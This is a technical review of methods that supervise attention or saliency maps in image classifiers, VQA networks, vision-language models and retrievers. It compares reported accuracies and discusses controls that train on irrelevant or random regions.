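Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) supervised true soft attention in an early study, *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*. Their network divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid and computes 196 new attention weights for each word of the caption. The labels came from Flickr30k Entities, where annotators had drawn a box around the object each noun phrase describes. The researchers scaled each box down to the grid's resolution, gave every cell inside it an equal share of the target attention, and added a cross-entropy loss between this target and the network's weights. Words such as "a" and "is", which refer to no region, contributed nothing to this loss.

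They measured alignment by making the network produce the reference captions and calculating what share of its attention fell inside the correct box. The share was 38% with ordinary training and 43% with supervision, compared with 32% for uniform attention. Supervision also raised BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 20.1 to 21.0.

In a second dataset, COCO, the masks have object names but no links to caption words. The researchers linked them by comparing word vectors, which matched "boy" with "person" but also "kitchen" with "spoon". For words that name a scene, they therefore spread the target evenly over the image. Even with these rough labels, BLEU-4 rose from 26.9 to 27.6. The researchers did not train with wrong regions as a control, so these small gains could come from regularisation.

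In many later vision papers, "attention" means a heatmap that researchers compute from gradients, most often with a method called Grad-CAM. A convolutional network's last layers produce a stack of feature maps A¹, …, A^K, each of which records how strongly one feature is present at each position of a coarse grid. If y is the score of a class and the grid has P positions, Grad-CAM computes

w_k = (1/P) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aᵢᵏ and heatmapᵢ = max(0, Σ_k w_k Aᵢᵏ)

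The weight w_k measures how much the class score would rise if feature k became stronger. A position is hot if it contains features that support the class. Researchers usually rescale the resulting map to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with a mask.

Unlike soft attention weights, the values in a Grad-CAM heatmap do not sum to one, so an entire object can have high values at once. The network also does not use the heatmap when it computes its answer. If Grad-CAM is trained to match masks, a fair check needs a different attribution method. As with attention weights, high values on a dog may reflect information about grass that a lower layer has already mixed into the dog's position.

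### Human attention maps and the irrelevant-region control

The case for supervising gradients instead of soft attention came from visual question answering, where a network answers a question about an image. Networks often learn to answer from the question alone, for instance by answering "yellow" whenever they are asked the colour of bananas. The VQA-CP benchmark penalises this by changing how often each answer occurs between training and test. The most common answer to "What sport …?" might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test.

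*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used maps of where people look. Volunteers had made the maps by sharpening parts of a blurred image until they could answer a question about it. These maps covered about 6% of the training data. The network splits each image into candidate object regions, and the researchers scored a region's importance by the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. Their loss, HINT, added the difference between two regions' gradient scores whenever the order of those scores was the reverse of the regions' order in the human map. For comparison, they applied the same ranking loss to the network's soft attention weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

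| Training | VQA-CP, all questions | VQA-CP, yes/no | VQA-CP, number | VQA-CP, other | Standard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.5 | 45.2 | 12.0 | 43.0 | 62.9 |
| Supervised soft attention | 39.4 | 43.0 | 11.9 | 45.0 | 63.2 |
| HINT | 46.7 | 67.3 | 10.6 | 45.9 | 63.4 |

Supervising soft attention did not improve overall performance on VQA-CP, while HINT, which supervises gradients, added seven points. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the layers after the attention step can produce an answer without using the image, and a loss on attention weights does not train those layers. A loss on gradients affects every layer. They also hid each region in turn and measured how much the answer's score changed. The rank correlation with this measure was 0.48 for gradients and 0.10 for attention weights.

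Two of their other results fit less well with the idea that the network had learned to use the right parts of the image. On new images, the rank correlation between the gradients and the human maps rose only from 0.007 to 0.06. Most of the improvement came from yes/no questions, where a network can gain many points just by losing a bias toward one answer.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this directly in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They retrained HINT with the human importance scores inverted, so that the regions people ignored became the target, and again with random scores.

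| Regions used by HINT | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | Standard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| Random, new in every epoch | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |

All four kinds of region raised test accuracy by about eight points, with no statistically significant differences between them. SCR, a similar method from the same year, scored 49.1% or 49.2% with every kind of region. Training accuracy fell each time, so Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss works by making the network rely less on how common each answer was in training. This raises accuracy on VQA-CP, where those frequencies are misleading, but lowers it on the standard benchmark, where they are useful. The small gain that Selvaraju and colleagues saw on the standard benchmark came from fine-tuning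 on the whole training set, whereas this comparison uses only the questions with human maps.

If forgetting is enough, the regions should be unnecessary. To test this, the researchers added a loss that trains the network to give every answer a score of zero, including the correct one. For the correct answer, this loss and the original one sum to −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5, so the network can never become confident. Applying the added loss to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% on VQA-CP, slightly better than HINT with human maps.

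The human maps had some effect. On the standard benchmark, HINT lost less accuracy with them than with wrong regions. More of its correct answers also came when it was most sensitive to one of the three regions that people found most relevant, but these were still only 30% of its correct answers. As with random tokens in text, most of the accuracy gain did not depend on marking the right places.

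*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), a later reply, attributes these results to problems with the labels and the tests. It reports that many training and test questions concern objects missing from the features the network receives, so guidance could not help the network find them. The usual way of turning human regions into labels also marks any detected object that overlaps them enough. In GQA, another set of questions about images, this marks an average of 5.4 objects per question, although only 2.6 match the question's meaning. Such noise could explain why human regions did no better than random ones, and cleaner labels might produce an additional gain. But noisy labels do not explain the eight-point gain from irrelevant regions, so any new result still needs to be compared with training on irrelevant regions.

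### Chest X-rays

Researchers often worry that a network trained on medical images recognises the hospital instead of the disease. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected that training with masks would fix this and that heatmaps would show the improvement. They started with artificial images containing one or two crosses. A marker in a bottom corner indicated the right answer in training and the wrong one in testing. A network trained without masks relied on the marker and got every test image wrong. Training with masks of the crosses moved the heatmaps away from the marker and improved the answers, and networks with better heatmaps tended to classify better.

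They then built two similar traps from real X-rays. For enlarged hearts, 90% of the training patients with the condition came from one of two hospital datasets, and the test set reversed this. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the hospitals differ visibly. For pneumonia, 90% of the sick patients in training had been X-rayed from one direction (front to back or back to front), and the test set again reversed this. The masks were boxes around the signs of disease.

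The table compares ordinary training with three ways of using the masks:

- Shuffled background: the network trains on images whose pixels outside the mask are in random order.
- GradMask: an extra loss penalises gradients outside the mask.
- ActDiff: an extra loss penalises any difference between the network's internal vectors for the full image and for the image with a shuffled background.

AUC here measures classification, with 0.5 for guessing. Overlap is the intersection-over-union between the mask and the most important pixels according to integrated gradients.

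| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

All three improved classification on both tasks, but better classification did not reliably come with better heatmaps. On hearts, the most accurate network's overlap barely improved. On pneumonia, ActDiff gave the highest AUC and the lowest overlap. GradMask also improved the heart heatmaps by a measure that had not guided training: when Viviano and colleagues made heatmaps by covering parts of the image and recording the change in output, overlap rose from 0.41 to 0.50.

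The masks helped only when the training data contained misleading correlations. When hospital and disease were unrelated in the training data, GradMask changed the heart AUC from 0.93 to 0.94, and ActDiff lowered it to 0.63.

The results probably differ from those on the artificial task because a mask shows where the evidence is but not which property of it matters. In the artificial task, the marker sat outside the mask, so the network could avoid it by looking inside. The direction of an X-ray changes how the lungs look as well as the shoulders, so a network can attend to the right box and still detect the direction. Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and the shifts unusually severe, but the problem resembles the film review in which the highlighted words include the director's name.

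### CAMAL: large changes in the heatmap, smaller ones in accuracy

Recent networks can match masks far more closely than these did. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, train the Grad-CAM heatmap for the correct class with the loss

L = L_task + λ(β − α)

where α is the mean heat inside the mask and β is the mean heat outside it. If the two cells inside a mask have values of 0.9 and 0.5, and the four outside have 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, then α = 0.7, β = 0.2 and the added loss is −0.5 at λ = 1. The minimum is −1, when every cell of the object is fully hot and everything else is cold. Earlier losses often penalised only β, which is also zero for a heatmap that is cold everywhere.

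This target requires more than correct classification does. A network might identify a breed of cat from its face, but the loss also penalises it for giving the tail too little attention. Hundal and colleagues chose this target because they believed reliable decisions should take the whole object into account.

Grad-CAM needs an extra backward pass, which would be slow to run separately for each image. Since one image's score does not depend on another image's features, the researchers add up the scores of a whole batch and differentiate the sum once. Even so, training took 30% to 73% longer for five of the six architectures, and at most 5% longer for ResNet-18. The method adds no computation after training.

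They tested convolutional networks, vision transformers and a hybrid on breast ultrasound scans, pet breeds and flower species. The two baselines were ordinary training and a method, based on recent work, that guides the heatmap towards regions derived from CLIP, a general model that matches images with text. The table shows averages over the six architectures, in percent. Overlap is the intersection-over-union between the mask and the pixels with heat above 0.7.

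| Dataset | Overlap: ordinary | Overlap: CLIP regions | Overlap: masks | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: CLIP regions | Accuracy: masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 7.6 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| Pets | 7.9 | 4.0 | 72.9 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 85.7 |
| Flowers | 5.6 | 9.8 | 72.9 | 93.6 | 94.7 | 94.9 |

The heatmaps changed greatly. The largest difference was for the vision transformer ViT on pets, with an overlap of 80.2% compared with 3.2% for CLIP guidance. The low scores for ordinary networks are partly due to how overlap is measured. If a pet fills 30% of the image and the hot area covers 3%, all of it on the pet's face, the overlap is only 10%, even though none of the hot area falls outside the pet.

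Accuracy changed much less. Compared with ordinary training, masks raised it in 16 of 18 combinations of architecture and dataset, by an average of about three points. The largest gains were 12 points, for two architectures that had done poorly on ultrasound. ViT's accuracy on pets fell from 86.6% to 84.0%.

CLIP guidance serves as an unintended control. Its heatmaps overlap the objects less than those of ordinary networks on two of the three datasets, yet it produced about 60% of the average accuracy gain. On pets, ViT reached 85.9% accuracy with CLIP guidance and 85.5% with masks. The CLIP regions are not random, so this is weaker evidence than Shrestha and colleagues' experiment, but it supports the same conclusion. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit may be better heatmaps, with more modest gains in accuracy.

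They also applied the loss to agents learning to play four scenarios of ViZDoom, which is based on the shooting game Doom. There is no correct class here, so the heatmap shows which pixels affect the agent's estimate of its future reward. The heatmap's overlap with the relevant objects rose significantly. The average reward also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

### What the faithfulness test measures

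The abstract of *CAMAL* reports that faithfulness improved by more than 35%. To measure faithfulness, Hundal and colleagues blacked out pixels, hottest first, and tracked the network's confidence, then restored pixels to a black image in the same order. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in the first test and recover quickly in the second. Compared with CLIP guidance, the area under the confidence curve was 39% lower for removal and 35.3% higher for restoration. Compared with ordinary training, the improvements were only 13.6% and 6.4%.

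The headline figure therefore depends on a weak comparison. Guiding a heatmap towards poor regions makes the test remove the wrong pixels. The object stays visible, so the network's confidence stays high whatever it relies on.

The test also ranks pixels with Grad-CAM, the same kind of map that the loss trains. It still checks more than whether training met its target, because it changes the input and observes the output. Greater fragility is unlikely to explain the whole result, since a fragile network should recover more slowly when pixels return. But, as with Zhong and colleagues' attention weights, the heatmap may have become a better guide to what the network already used, without the network relying more on the object. For example, an ordinary network may depend on the whole cat while Grad-CAM highlights only the face.

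Researchers could test whether mask training increases reliance on the object by removing the same pixels, such as the whole object or the whole background, from every network's input images. If it does, the mask-trained network should lose less confidence than an ordinary one when the background is removed.

### Steering vision transformers away from backgrounds

Tests on unusual images provide evidence that does not depend on any heatmap. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) adjusted pretrained classifiers with only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. A language model listed visible features of each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak. A segmentation model then found these features in the images, and their combined area became the mask.

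The guided attribution is AttnLRP, which passes the class score backwards through the transformer's layers and divides it among the patches. One loss term, −log Φ averaged over the mask, raises the relevance Φ of the marked features. A second term, −log(1 − Φ) averaged over the rest of the image, lowers the relevance there. A third term rewards the network for confidence in its own prediction, which prevents accuracy from collapsing.

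The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of versions of ViT, including one that used masks of whole objects. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard models get wrong, and ObjectNet contains images of household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

| Test images | Before | Whole-object masks | Feature masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ordinary) | 81.5 | 80.3 | 82.6 |
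| ImageNet-A | 16.1 | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| ObjectNet | 35.1 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Rotated objects | 39.2 | 46.3 | 46.8 |
| Artworks and cartoons | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Sketches | 35.5 | 36.0 | 36.3 |

These gains are large for so little data. They are smallest on artworks and sketches, which often have plain backgrounds, as expected if the network had come to rely less on the background. Classes absent from fine-tuning also improved. Across four architectures, their accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.0 points, compared with 7.3 points for the classes used in fine-tuning.

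Whole-object masks produced most of the improvement. The two-point advantage of feature masks over whole-object masks is less certain, because different tables in the paper give ViT's accuracy on ImageNet-A with feature masks as 24.1%, 26.1% and 27.8%, a range wider than two points.

It is also unclear how much the masks contribute. When Elisha and colleagues removed the term that lowers relevance outside the mask, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the term that raises relevance inside it made no difference. On ObjectNet, removing either term lowered accuracy by less than a point. They removed only one term at a time and did not try random masks, so some of the gain could come from the confidence term or from regularisation. The irrelevant-region control from 2020 would take little compute here, since fine-tuning needs only 1,500 images.

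### Do coarse or noisy masks still help?

Masks can be incomplete, too large or wrong, and how much this matters depends on the loss. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) compared two losses while enlarging the boxes around objects. The Energy loss, which rewards the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box, was robust to the enlargement. An L1 loss, which penalises the absolute difference between heatmap and box at every position, became less effective as the boxes grew. Like the mass loss described earlier, the Energy loss allows attribution to fall on the object alone, without filling the spare space around it. A loss like CAMAL's should be more sensitive to enlarged boxes because it rewards heat on every pixel inside them.

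The same study found that annotating 10% of the images gave gains similar to those from annotating all of them, and that annotating 1% gave slightly worse results. A team with a limited budget may therefore do better to draw rough boxes on a fraction of its images than precise outlines on all of them.

Elisha and colleagues normally discard features that the segmentation model rarely finds. Without this filter, accuracy on ImageNet-A was 26.0% instead of 27.9%, still far above the original network. A very strict filter lowered accuracy more, to 24.6%, presumably because it discarded useful features along with the noise.

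Automatic masks that ignore the task can be worse than no masks. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on eight sets of photographs, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras. They supervised its Grad-CAM heatmap with three kinds of mask: outlines from the general segmentation model Segment Anything, the brightness of each pixel, and masks from their own method, ALIGN. The second column shows the average of the accuracies they report.

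| Mask | Average accuracy, % | Datasets on which it beat no mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | – |
| Segment Anything | 82.1 | 2 of 8 |
| Pixel brightness | 82.4 | 4 of 8 |
| ALIGN | 84.2 | 6 of 8 |

Hong and colleagues write that the first two kinds of mask improve on having none, but both gave lower accuracy on average than no mask. Brightness masks, which carry almost no information about where the animal is, did better than Segment Anything's masks on six of the eight datasets. One reason is that Segment Anything sometimes outlined the surroundings instead of the object, or outlined almost nothing.

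ALIGN trains a small second network to produce the masks. This network learns to keep the parts of the image that let the classifier identify the correct class and to leave out parts that don't. Extra loss terms keep the mask small and smooth. Training alternates between the two networks, and the classifier is trained to bring its heatmap closer to the latest mask. When the researchers trained on one set of everyday photographs and tested on another, ALIGN had the highest accuracy of five methods in 8 of 12 pairings. Its accuracy averaged 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training, though it was nearly eight points worse in one pairing.

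ALIGN's masks also depend on what the classifier already uses. If the classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, the second network can lower its loss by keeping the grass, and training then pushes the heatmap towards the grass. A person can draw a mask that excludes features the classifier relies on, so human-drawn masks are more useful against a known spurious correlation, provided that the spurious feature lies outside the mask.

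## Evidence labels in language and multimodal models

A classifier gives one answer per input, so researchers can supervise the attention of a single classification token. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and computes new attention weights for each token in every head of every layer. Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), has 36 layers of 32 heads, so it computes about 230,000 sets of weights while writing 200 tokens. Labels for these models usually mark whole passages in a long text or boxes in an image, so they are coarser than highlighted words.

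### Which tokens, layers and heads to supervise

Which token to supervise depends on when the model needs the evidence. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2025) trains models to answer questions about images with a number, a yes or no, or coordinates. It supervises the last token of the answer, on the expectation that this token sums up what the model has gathered. The models in *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reason in writing before they answer, so the paper supervises up to 64 tokens from the whole response. *EASE-TTT* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supervises the last token of the question, which comes before the model starts writing. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (Vargas, Valem and colleagues, 2026) trains a retriever, which writes nothing, and supervises the classification token that represents each passage.

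Vision-language models give little of their attention to the image. In Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's measurements, the last answer token gave the image 10.9% of its attention in LLaVA-1.5 and 2.3% in Qwen2.5-VL. Both image studies therefore rescale the attention within the image to sum to one before comparing it with the labels. The loss then controls how attention is distributed within the image, but not how much the image receives. If a head gives the image 2% of its attention and half of that falls on the evidence, a perfect match with the labels raises the evidence's share of total attention only from 1% to 2%.

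The studies disagree about which layers to supervise. Hu and colleagues supervised one layer at a time in Qwen3-VL-4B and averaged the scores on three benchmarks. The average was 78.6 for a layer a quarter of the way up, 80.4 halfway up, 81.8 two thirds of the way up and 78.1 for the last layer. Without an attention loss it was 79.6, so supervising a badly chosen layer was worse than supervising none. Yuan and colleagues also got their best results from intermediate layers. They suggest that early layers mostly gather local context, while the last layers prepare the prediction. A middle layer can already identify the relevant passage, and the layers above it can still use what it retrieves.

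Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found the opposite on a task that involves counting where two lines cross. Supervising every layer gave 70.2% accuracy, the last layer alone 65.4%, and layers 13 to 16 only 63.0%, barely above the 62.6% of ordinary training. The five-point gap between supervising every layer and supervising only the last is about 12 images in a test set of about 240, and the tasks also differ. Supervising every layer is still attractive because it leaves the model fewer places to keep using other evidence. Ferreira and colleagues' networks "hacked" a loss on the top layer by using such evidence elsewhere.

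Most of these studies average the heads before applying the loss, which allows some heads to attend elsewhere. On the line-crossing task, supervising each head separately lowered accuracy to 67.3%, and supervising only five heads lowered it to 64.8%. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) instead chose the two heads whose match with the evidence best predicted correct answers. A correlation doesn't show that a head affects the output. To test for such an effect, *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) steered the attention of selected heads towards an object and checked whether the model then described it. Steering randomly chosen heads from a similar range of layers worked much less well.

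For each study, the table shows where the labels came from and whether the researchers also trained on incorrect labels.

| Study | Layers | Supervised tokens | Source of labels | Wrong-label control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esmaeilkhani and Latecki | All | Last answer token | Geometry of drawn images; human marks on photographs | None |
| Hu and colleagues | One, two thirds of the way up | Up to 64 response tokens | AI models, with a human audit | Random and displaced boxes |
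| Berger and colleagues | Two heads in layer 22 of 36 | Statements about the image | Object detector | Fixed central rectangle |
| Yuan and colleagues | Layer 14 | Last question token | The model's own scores | None |
| Vargas and colleagues | Last | Classification token | Human experts | None |

All but Berger and colleagues use KL divergence, although it did worst in Cui and colleagues' comparison of losses for document retrieval.

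### Exact labels for drawn images

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki use the only labels in this group that are correct by construction. In the line-crossing task, they compute where the lines meet and mark those patches. In a tracing task, where the model predicts whether a line connects two boxes, they mark the patches along the line. They blur the marks slightly and add a forward KL term to the ordinary loss, with weight λ = 1.

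For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised accuracy from 62.6% to 70.2% on crossings and from 53.8% to 62.2% on tracing. On a third task, giving the coordinates of a red cell in a grid, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 44.9%. That gain is less surprising because the attention label marks the location the model has to report. On RefCOCO, a large set of photographs in which the model locates a described object, accuracy was already above 86% and rose by less than one point.

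The gains are largest on tasks with at most a few thousand training questions. Random tokens also helped BERT most when data were scarce, so testing randomly placed marks would be especially informative here.

### Attention supervision during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model writes several responses to each question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the better responses more likely. The reward does not distinguish an answer based on the image from a lucky guess. Attention can help tell them apart, but imperfectly. *Mind's Eye* (2026), which tests models on visual puzzles, found a correlation of 0.34 between accuracy and attention to the correct option, and models still made many mistakes when that attention was high.

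Hu and colleagues add a loss on attention, in a method they call EASE:

L = L_RL + λ · KL(α‖q)

Here α is the attention within the image, averaged over heads, and q is the target. Each evidence box becomes a bell curve centred on the box, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the box's width horizontally and a quarter of its height vertically. The target is 90% the average of these curves and 10% an even spread over the image.

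The even spread matters because reversed KL heavily penalises attention where the target is close to zero. Three box widths from the centre, the bell curve falls to e⁻⁷² of its peak. Without the even spread, putting 1% of the attention there would add about 0.7 to the loss. In an image of 1,000 tokens, the even spread gives each token a share of at least 0.0001, which reduces the penalty to about 0.05. Removing the even spread lowered the average on the three benchmarks from 81.8 to 79.8.

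The attention loss applies only to responses with a correct final answer. Applying it to all responses lowered the average to 78.4, perhaps because it taught the model to look at the right object while describing it wrongly.

The next table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of perception, hallucination, mathematics and logic. The baseline was trained on the same questions with DAPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

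| Model | Before | DAPO | DAPO with attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.8 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.1 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4 | 78.4 | 80.9 |

The attention loss improved every model on every benchmark. To find out whether the boxes were responsible, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with altered boxes and compared averages on the same three benchmarks as before:

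| Evidence boxes | Average |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.8 |
| Half of them slightly displaced | 81.2 |
| No attention loss | 79.6 |
| All moved off the evidence | 76.3 |
| Random positions | 76.2 |

Training with wrong boxes hurt performance, so regularisation alone cannot explain the gain. Stacey and colleagues saw the same pattern with shuffled labels, but in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments, irrelevant regions helped as much as those marked by humans. One possible reason for the difference is that a network can score higher on Shrestha and colleagues' benchmark by losing its training biases. Another is that Qwen3-VL already has useful attention patterns, which random targets disrupt.

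The boxes are guesses produced by a series of models. GPT-4.1-mini reads the question and answer and lists the objects needed to verify the answer. The object detector Grounding DINO and a second vision-language model locate them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejects boxes that look wrong. The external models cost about $48 for 128,000 examples. Three students who had no other part in the project checked 1,000 examples. They judged 95.3% of the boxes valid and found that the boxes sufficed to verify the answer in 97.8% of examples. The boxes are probably accurate enough even though they are not oracle labels, because small displacements hardly mattered.

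The best weight for the attention loss was only λ = 0.001, and very large weights reduced accuracy. Hu and colleagues conclude that this loss should guide training without dominating it. One reason is that the target is the same for every supervised token, whatever the token's role. If a question compares two cups, the words "the left cup is red" should draw on the left cup, but the target divides attention between both. Words such as "therefore" may not need the image at all. A small weight lets the model depart from the target in these cases.

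### Masking the evidence and suppressing attention to it

Hu and colleagues then tested what the models rely on, using 1,000 held-out examples. In the first test, they masked the labelled evidence in the image and, as a control, a region of the same size and shape elsewhere. In the second, they left the image intact. At the supervised layer, they removed the response tokens' attention to the evidence and redistributed it among the other image tokens. For the control, they removed the same amount of attention from tokens outside the evidence. The table shows accuracy in percent.

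| Test | Model | Unchanged | Evidence | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | DAPO | 79.0 | 19.6 | 73.4 | 53.8 |
| Masking | EASE | 82.3 | 10.9 | 76.1 | 65.2 |
| Suppression | DAPO | 79.0 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 2.8 |
| Suppression | EASE | 82.3 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 6.1 |

Masking directly tests what the answer depends on, which a heatmap does not. It also removes the same region for both models, so a misleading heatmap cannot affect the result, as it could in the deletion test for CAMAL. General fragility is unlikely to explain the result either, because masking the control region lowered the two models' scores by similar amounts, 5.6 and 6.2 points.

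EASE was more accurate than DAPO with the evidence visible but less accurate with it masked. Given only the question, the models scored 12.8% and 12.5%, so the rest of the masked image still added about seven points for DAPO and nothing for EASE. Some of DAPO's extra correct answers may have come from spurious correlations and some from useful context, and the test can't separate the two. DAPO's gap was already 53.8 points, so most of the reliance on evidence was there before the attention loss was added.

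The suppression test checks whether supervised attention affects the answer. Suppressing it lowered EASE's score by 7.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the control, so the supervised layer had become more important to the answer. But masking the evidence caused a drop of 71.4 points, so most of the information must reach the answer through other layers or through the question tokens, which can also attend to the image.

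Neither test included a model trained on random boxes. Both used examples labelled by the same kind of pipeline as the training data, so they don't show whether the greater reliance carries over to other kinds of images.

### An independent rerun, and a model that changed its text

Berger and colleagues retrained EASE because Hu and colleagues had not released their training data or a trained model. They used about 8,000 examples with existing boxes. On benchmarks of natural images, EASE beat DAPO by 2.5 points, in line with the original result. But DAPO scored slightly below the model it started from, so EASE's gain over that starting model was smaller, at 2.1 points.

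On a broader set of 25 benchmarks, EASE averaged 62.9, barely above the starting model's 62.7. A model trained by reinforcement learning without an attention signal averaged 63.5, but it used different training software and a different algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attention loss. The results do show that the choice of baseline and benchmarks can matter as much as the attention loss.

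Berger and colleagues' method, Self-Saliency, takes its labels from what the model writes. If the model writes "there is a red car on the left", an object detector finds the car, and the model is rewarded for attending to it while writing that sentence. The trained model averaged 64.3 on the 25 benchmarks. Replacing the detected regions with a fixed rectangle in the centre of the image gave 63.4, no better than training without an attention reward. Where the detected regions are seems to matter, but the advantage is under one point, and the published error bars do not cover variation between training runs.

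Training unexpectedly changed the model's writing more than its attention. Its responses shrank from 230 to 150 tokens and referred to larger regions, which are easier to match. When Berger and colleagues fed the same text to the model before and after training, the two rewarded heads gave the named regions 46.2% of their image attention both times. Across all heads in the layer, the share rose only from 61.2% to 62.1%.

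A model that writes its own reasoning can thus satisfy an attention target by describing what it already attends to. A reward makes this easy because it only makes some responses more likely than others. The gradient of the EASE loss acts directly on the attention scores, and the loss's boxes come from the question and answer, so rewording a response does not change the target.

### Adapting a model to one document

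In Yuan and colleagues' method, which is unrelated to EASE despite its name, the attention loss acts at test time. Small language models often miss the answer in a long document even when it is there. EASE-TTT briefly trains the model on each new document and question before it answers:

1. Split the document into passages.
2. Score each passage by how much easier the question's words become to predict when the passage comes first, and select the best four.
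3. Set a target that gives 60% of the attention to the selected passages and 40% to everything else.
4. Train for 15 steps to reduce the forward KL divergence between this target and the attention of the last question token.
5. Answer from the whole document.

When four 512-token passages are selected from a 32,768-token document, each selected token's target is about 22 times that of any other token. The model still has access to the rest of the document, so a poor selection does less damage than it would if the model received only the selected passages.

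Training changes only small additions to the query computation. The document's keys and values stay fixed, which saves recomputing them after every step. The method took 9.1 seconds per question on average, compared with 6.7 for next-token training on random passages.

The next table compares ways of training Qwen3-1.7B before each answer. Next-token training teaches the model to predict the words of a passage, as in ordinary language-model training.

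| Training before each answer | HotpotQA | QASPER | MultiFieldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 29.9 | 39.1 |
| Next token, random passages | 33.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Next token, selected passages | 30.5 | 37.0 | 43.7 |
| Attention, selected passages | 36.6 | 39.2 | 44.6 |
| Attention, passages selected by keywords | 36.5 | 38.4 | 44.1 |

On the same selected passages, the attention loss beat next-token training by 6.1 points on HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from several places, and by 2.2 and 0.9 points on the other two tasks. A plausible explanation is that next-token training doesn't teach the question's tokens to attend to the passage, since a model can predict the next word of a passage largely from the words just before it.

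The table also gives reason for caution about the labels. Under next-token training, selected passages did no better overall than random ones. On QASPER, random passages produced 7.3 of the 9.3 points gained, so much of the improvement there did not require finding the evidence. Selecting passages by keywords worked almost as well as selecting them by the model's own scores, which could mean that both methods find the evidence or that the exact choice matters little. Training attention towards random passages would settle this, but Yuan and colleagues do not report doing so.

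They also do not report how often the selected passages contain the answer. *AttnComp* (2025) uses supervised attention to decide which documents a language model receives. It checks model-made labels by giving the labelled documents to a language model and discarding the labels if the model's answer is wrong. When no document is relevant, it trains attention towards the instruction.

A loss on layer 14 produces no gradient for the layers above it, so it changes only the query additions up to that layer. Layer 14 is in the middle of the study's two Qwen models, which have 28 layers each, but it would be near the top of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16. That may be why the average gain over next-token training on random passages was 0.5 points for Llama, compared with 1.2 and 1.9 for the Qwen models.

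Training data can also direct a model towards evidence, without an attention loss. *LongCrafter* (2026) changed only the training examples, using questions built around evidence in long texts. Its models gave more attention to the evidence than models trained on other datasets did.

### Expert evidence in a retriever

Vargas and colleagues worked on an earlier step, finding the passages that a language model will read. Their retriever, CERA, turns the query and each passage into vectors and ranks passages by similarity. Its main loss penalises the retriever unless the query is closer, by a set margin, to a passage with evidence than to one without. A second loss aligns attention with evidence that experts marked in clinical trial reports. Within the marked text, nouns and verbs get a weight of 1.0 and words such as "the" get 0.2.

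| λ | Top passage has evidence, % | Evidence passages in top ten, % | Overlap with expert marks (F1) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.9 | 74.4 | 0.524 | 0.106 | 0.207 |
| 0.01 | 24.7 | 73.5 | 0.529 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 22.9 | 71.1 | 0.528 | 0.111 | 0.094 |

As λ rose, retrieval got worse but sufficiency improved (lower is better). Vargas and colleagues conclude that the explanations became more faithful, but comprehensiveness hardly changed. Overlap with the experts' marks hardly changed either, so the improvement in sufficiency is unlikely to have come from the retriever learning what counts as evidence.

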